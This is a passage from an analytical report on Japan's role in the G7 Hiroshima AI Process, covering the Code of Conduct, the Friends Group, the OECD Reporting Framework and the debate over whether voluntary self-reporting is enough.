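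The Code has elements of both camps' positions. It is voluntary, as the United States and Japan wanted, but it also takes a risk-based approach and declares some uses of AI "not acceptable", which resembles the EU's treatment of the worst risks. It does not specify who decides which uses those are. The governments presented the Code as guidance for developers to follow while governments worked on "more enduring" rules, and promised to revise it as the technology changed.

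The Code sometimes says that organisations "commit" to things, although governments wrote it and developers were free to ignore it. The G7 did promise to propose ways of monitoring whether organisations followed it, and this promise later led to the OECD's Reporting Framework.

### The December framework

The leaders had also told their ministers to finish a wider policy framework by the end of the year. The ministers met online on 1 December, and Junji Suzuki, who had replaced Matsumoto in September, chaired the discussion of AI. Kono chaired a separate one on data flows, according to MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2023). Nishimura said at the meeting that countries were writing AI rules at the same time and that Japan wanted those rules to be interoperable so that companies could easily work across borders, according to his ministry's *G7 Digital & Tech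 Ministers' Meeting Held* (2023).

The framework combined the OECD's report, the guiding principles, the Code and some joint projects, such as research on detecting disinformation. Most of this already existed, but the principles for everyone involved with AI, including the companies that deploy it and the people who use it, were new. Iida had told the Kyoto audience that the working group would turn to them in the second half of its work. The ministers applied the eleven developer principles to everybody, where relevant, and added a twelfth on improving digital literacy about risks such as disinformation and helping to detect vulnerabilities. Users and deployers got little guidance of their own, because the other eleven kept the wording that the negotiators had chosen for developers.

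The ministers also adopted a work plan to seek support for the principles and the Code from more countries and companies. The leaders endorsed the whole package on 6 December. Matsuo thought it especially important that the G7 had finished within seven months. "Speed is of the essence here," he said, because the technology was advancing so fast.

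## What have they argued for since, and how well has it worked?

Since 2023, Iida and successive ministers have argued that a voluntary agreement can make AI more trustworthy if enough governments support it and companies show publicly how they apply it. MIC brings governments together in the Friends Group, which grew from 49 countries and regions in May 2024 to 66 in March 2026. Companies publish their reports through the OECD's Reporting Framework, and 25 organisations had done so by May 2026. Governments have signed up faster than companies, but joining requires very little of a government.

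### Iida on freedom and trust

Iida explained his thinking at greatest length in *IGF京都2023を終えて* (Iida, 2024), an article about the Kyoto forum. It begins with Emmanuel Macron, the French president, who told the 2018 forum in Paris that the internet was lawless. Macron wanted a third way between the laissez-faire of the American west coast and Chinese state management. Iida thought Macron was frustrated because he wanted the internet's economic benefits for France but knew that direct regulation from above does not always work.

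Iida's own answer comes from "data free flow with trust", an idea Japan promoted as G20 president in 2019. A modern economy needs data to move across borders, and protecting privacy, intellectual property, security and consumers makes people trust those flows. Iida concluded that freedom and trust strengthen each other, so governments don't have to choose between them. He hoped that Japan's internet would become a place for open innovation, neither lawless nor run by the state.

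This is probably right in general, since people avoid services they distrust. But some protections can still restrict data flows, as when a privacy law stops a company from sending customer records abroad. Iida did not discuss how to settle such cases.

He also defended the multi-stakeholder approach, and wanted the Kyoto forum to show the approach's value before a UN review in 2025. More than 6,000 people attended in person, against a target of 5,000. He was less happy with Japan's part in the debate. He called the country practically a model for how well its companies, researchers and officials cooperate on internet safety, but they had long struggled to use that experience to contribute abroad.

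Iida applied similar reasoning to AI in June 2025, when he moderated a session at the Internet Governance Forum. The transcript, Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025), is machine-made and garbles some of his remarks, but his main points are clear. He repeated his arguments from Kyoto that governance should make people comfortable using AI and that different countries' rules should be interoperable. He wanted those rules to share a foundation of human-centredness, democratic values, transparency and accountability. Although he had been trying in 2023 to win the Europeans over to soft law, he also praised the European Commission for consulting widely on the code of practice under its AI Act.

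Melinda Claybaugh of Meta agreed about interoperability and asked governments to connect the frameworks they already had before writing any more principles. "Everybody talks the same language at every forum," said Abhishek Singh, from India's IT ministry. He wanted action, starting with access to at least 50,000 of the specialised chips that run AI. Interoperable rules would help Meta, which sells in many countries, but would do little for Singh's researchers, who lacked the computing power to build anything the rules might cover.

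### Takaichi and Hayashi on growth

As prime minister, Takaichi has spoken of AI mainly as a source of growth that depends on trust. In *Video Message from Prime Minister Takaichi for AI Impact Summit*, Takaichi (2026) told the February summit in India that AI was "the pillar of my Japan Growth Strategy". She called trustworthiness the key to reducing AI's risks, promised to promote investment in trustworthy AI, and said Japan wanted to host an AI summit as soon as possible.

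In March, Noriko Horiuchi, a state minister at MIC, read out a message from Takaichi to the Friends Group. In *Message by Sanae Takaichi, Prime Minister of Japan*, Takaichi (2026) recalled her 2016 proposal for international discussions and said it had led to the AI R&D guidelines. This account is more accurate than her 2017 claim that the other countries had accepted the principles.

At the G7 summit in Evian, France, on 17 June, she gave more attention to the dangers of AI. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026), she told the other leaders and a dozen AI company chiefs that frontier AI (the most capable systems) posed serious risks as well as opportunities. She raised concerns about cybersecurity in finance, telecommunications and electricity, and asked for AI development that protects children.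 But she also presented trustworthy AI as something Japan would be good at making. She said the country would invest in AI for particular industries and in AI that controls machines, using its factories' know-how as training data.

Takaichi was already interested in growth in 2016, when she expected AI to transform the economy. But that year she also gave the G7 a list of things for developers to do, including keeping AI under human control. In February and March 2026 she talked about safety and presented trustworthiness partly as a selling point, but she mentioned neither duties for developers nor human control.

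Hayashi, as minister, was more concerned with administration. In his New Year greeting for 2026, he promised to recruit more supporting countries and to help companies that follow the Code of Conduct. He also promised to help supply domestic developers with good Japanese-language training data and to support research on how to evaluate AI. These plans were a small part of the message, which also covered online fraud, undersea cables and the future of broadcasting.

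### The Friends Group

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched the Friends Group at the OECD's ministerial meeting in May 2024. It gained only ten members in the next year and a half, then seven more in the four months before its March 2026 meeting. The members listed in Iida's slides from late 2025 include the United States, the European Union, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, but not China, Brazil or South Africa.

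Members support the "spirit" of the Hiroshima AI Process and exchange information, but they do not promise to apply the Code to their companies. MIC added a Partners Community for companies and international organisations in February 2025, and it grew from 16 participants to 38 in about a year. According to MIC's summary of March 2025, partners take on no obligations, financial or otherwise.

Iida chaired the first in-person meeting, held in Tokyo on 27 and 28 February 2025, and officials from about 40 countries and regions attended. MIC wanted to reach developing countries, train their officials in AI policy, and get more developers to use the Reporting Framework. Wider use of the Framework was supposed to make the Code effective in practice.

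The second meeting, in March 2026, attracted more senior people but fewer members. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) records 190 participants, including ministers from nine countries. Japan was the only G7 country to send a minister. Of the 66 members, 34 came. Brazil, whose diplomat had warned Iida in Kyoto about too many separate forums, sent an observer. The ministry's account does not mention Iida; Takuo Imagawa gave the ministry's presentation.

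The members also agreed on an action plan for the following year. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) divided it into AI governance and putting AI to use, and all of it is voluntary. Some of the projects are new and specific:

- The World Bank and MIC will run AI Academy courses in Japan for Friends Group members, on skills, infrastructure and AI in local languages.
- Thailand's foreign ministry will host a workshop to test an OECD toolkit that helps governments turn AI principles into policy.
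- SaferAI, a European non-profit, will bring researchers together to work on estimating large-scale risks from frontier AI.
- Singapore and Japan will compare the Code with the AI guide of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, item by item.

The comparison with ASEAN's guide is the most direct test of Iida's idea of interoperability. MIC already considers the two texts equivalent in their main content, so the comparison should show whether a company that follows one must do much more to follow the other.

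Many of the other entries describe things companies were already doing. Autodesk, a software company, listed the 40 or so "transparency cards" it had already published about its AI features, and Google listed its existing model documentation. The plan names only four of the 66 member governments as leading a project: Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt. Most members seem content to be listed as members and attend when convenient.

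### The Reporting Framework

In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 digital ministers agreed to develop a way to monitor whether developers follow the Code. The OECD opened the Reporting Framework on 7 February 2025. Organisations fill in an online questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers on its website. The organisations must attest that the information is accurate to the best of their knowledge and report again at least every 12 months, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

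The questionnaire has seven sections and 39 questions, according to MIC's June 2026 guide for new participants. The numbers in the right-hand column refer to the Code's eleven actions.

| Section | What organisations describe | Actions in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and assessing risks | How they classify risks and test for them | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| Managing risks and information security | Measures against harm and cyberattacks; data quality, privacy and intellectual property | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
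| Transparency about advanced systems | What they publish on abilities, limits and data sources | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Governance and incidents | Internal policies, records of incidents and staff training | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Marking AI-generated content | Labels, watermarks and records of where content came from | 7, 10 |
| Research and investment | Work on AI safety and on reducing risks to society | 1, 8 |
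| Human and global interests | Digital literacy and projects on problems such as climate change | 9 |

Twenty organisations had reported by June 2025. Iida's slides classify ten as AI developers, seven as deployers (which use AI in their own products or services) and three as advisory or research bodies. Seven were Japanese and six American. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic took part, as did a Korean preparatory school and a German data privacy consultancy. The consultancy's report was 9 pages long, Anthropic's was 10, OpenAI's was 30 and Microsoft's was 60. Such different documents are hard to compare, and Iida said at the 2025 forum that "we found those reports a little bit difficult to read up and understand".

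Growth then nearly stopped. According to Iida's slides, people had created more than 140 user accounts and begun over 20 further reports, yet MIC counted only 25 participating organisations on 1 May 2026, nine of them Japanese and seven American. Meta was not one of the 25, although Claybaugh had praised the Hiroshima principles the previous June.

The OECD launched a simpler version on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Participants can now answer many questions by choosing from a list. According to the OECD (2026), the new form covers AI agents and separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each group can focus on the questions relevant to it. MIC counted 57 organisations that had pledged to use it. The OECD asked for reports by 1 September to include in its next analysis.

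If all the organisations that pledged to report do so, participation will more than double, and the share of participants that develop advanced AI, for whom the G7 wrote the Code, will fall further. Many of those that pledged are French companies that mostly use AI or build products with it, such as the operator of the Paris metro. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were on the OECD's list at the launch, but Google and Anthropic, which had both reported in 2025, were not. Both may still report, as the OECD accepts submissions at any time.

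### What the reporting companies said

Arisa Ema, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, worked with Fumiko Kudo and Toshiya Jitsuzumi to interview 11 of the first companies to report: seven Japanese companies, including NEC and SoftBank, plus Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. They published the detailed results in July 2025 in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*.

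Ema (2025) reported in a set of slides, *広島AIプロセス(HAIP)報告枠組みとは*, that the companies often could not tell whether a question was about one AI system or the whole company's policy, or whether to answer as a developer or a provider. They also had different readers in mind, from regulators to customers to their own staff. Companies that sell to other businesses found disclosure especially delicate. Some staff struggled to persuade their managers that a report was worth the trouble, partly because few people had heard of the Hiroshima AI Process. But several found that collecting the information helped them understand what their own company was doing.

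The OECD and MIC have answered most of the practical complaints. The new questionnaire asks organisations about their role, and MIC's guide includes a glossary and advice on each question. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) also wrote a handbook for organisations preparing a report. Low awareness is harder to fix, though the number of pledges is a good sign.

The companies' fear of being ranked is a deeper problem. They wanted the framework to stay voluntary and free of grades, and the researchers recommended that readers give companies credit for reporting and avoid using their answers for negative ratings. Yet the OECD (2026) promotes the reports as "comparable information" that builds accountability. Some companies will look worse than others if customers and journalists compare the reports, but a careless company has little reason to improve if nobody does. The OECD can't fully satisfy both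 the companies and the readers, and so far it has leaned towards the companies.

Ema's team interviewed only people who had completed a report, so the results are of little help in explaining why other companies didn't take part.

### Is self-reporting enough?

Some outside researchers accept the voluntary approach but want better evidence. According to a summary by the Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a Mexican university, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues recommended in January 2026 that organisations be more open about audits, so that readers could distinguish what a company had done from what it intended to do. They also recommended stronger incentives to take part, eligibility for more Friends Group countries, and a stable core of questions with modules that the OECD could update. The OECD's revision in May kept the seven sections and added newer technology, which is close to their last suggestion.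 But organisations still vouch for their own answers, so the recommendation on audits remains largely unmet.

In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa welcomed the Code as a promising sign of international alignment but thought much of its potential was still unrealised. They asked how it would make different countries' rules interoperable and what it added to other international efforts. The G7 could answer these questions by revising the Code, as it promised to do, but governments have put their effort into the questionnaire instead. MIC's June 2026 guide still lists the eleven actions of October 2023.

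Supporters see the lack of enforcement as an advantage. The World Economic Forum (2025) endorsed a description of the process as a "third way" that relies on stewardship and openness, and argued that it lets countries without AI institutions adopt shared principles before they regulate. This is a fair defence of the Code as a starting point, but a weaker argument for relying on it for frontier AI, where a developer that cuts corners could cause harm well beyond its customers.

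Domestic law could add some pressure to report. Japan's AI law of 2025 has no penalties, but it provides for government guidelines in line with international norms and lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI. Ema suggested that the Reporting Framework might in practice become Japan's standard for AI disclosure. A large Japanese company would then find it awkward not to report, even though it could legally refuse.

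### Support from other governments

Objections from the United States and others blocked a G20 ministerial declaration in September 2025. The ministers were discussing much more than the Hiroshima AI Process, so the failure was not a rejection of Japan's work in particular. South Africa's statement as chair still reaffirmed the G20's 2019 AI principles, and Japan's delegates used the meeting to promote the Hiroshima process. Iida's slides quote a memorandum in which Japan and the United States agreed to improve their understanding of each other's AI guidelines to bring practices closer together. The United States seems more willing to accept interoperability in a bilateral deal than at the G20.

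The G7 has remained friendlier. In a declaration adopted in Paris on 29 May 2026, its digital ministers commended the new Reporting Framework and welcomed the Friends Group's expansion, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026). Horiuchi, who represented the ministry, had asked for more developing countries in the Friends Group and more small companies among those reporting. The United States took part, which was some evidence that it still supported the voluntary approach.

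By the autumn the ministers were paying more attention to the most capable systems. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (Akinai, 2026) reported that they met online on 20 October to discuss AI security and the protection of young people. The chair issued a statement on the safety of frontier AI that included a high-level expert group as one option. Such a group could let governments examine those risks together without waiting for companies to fill in a questionnaire.
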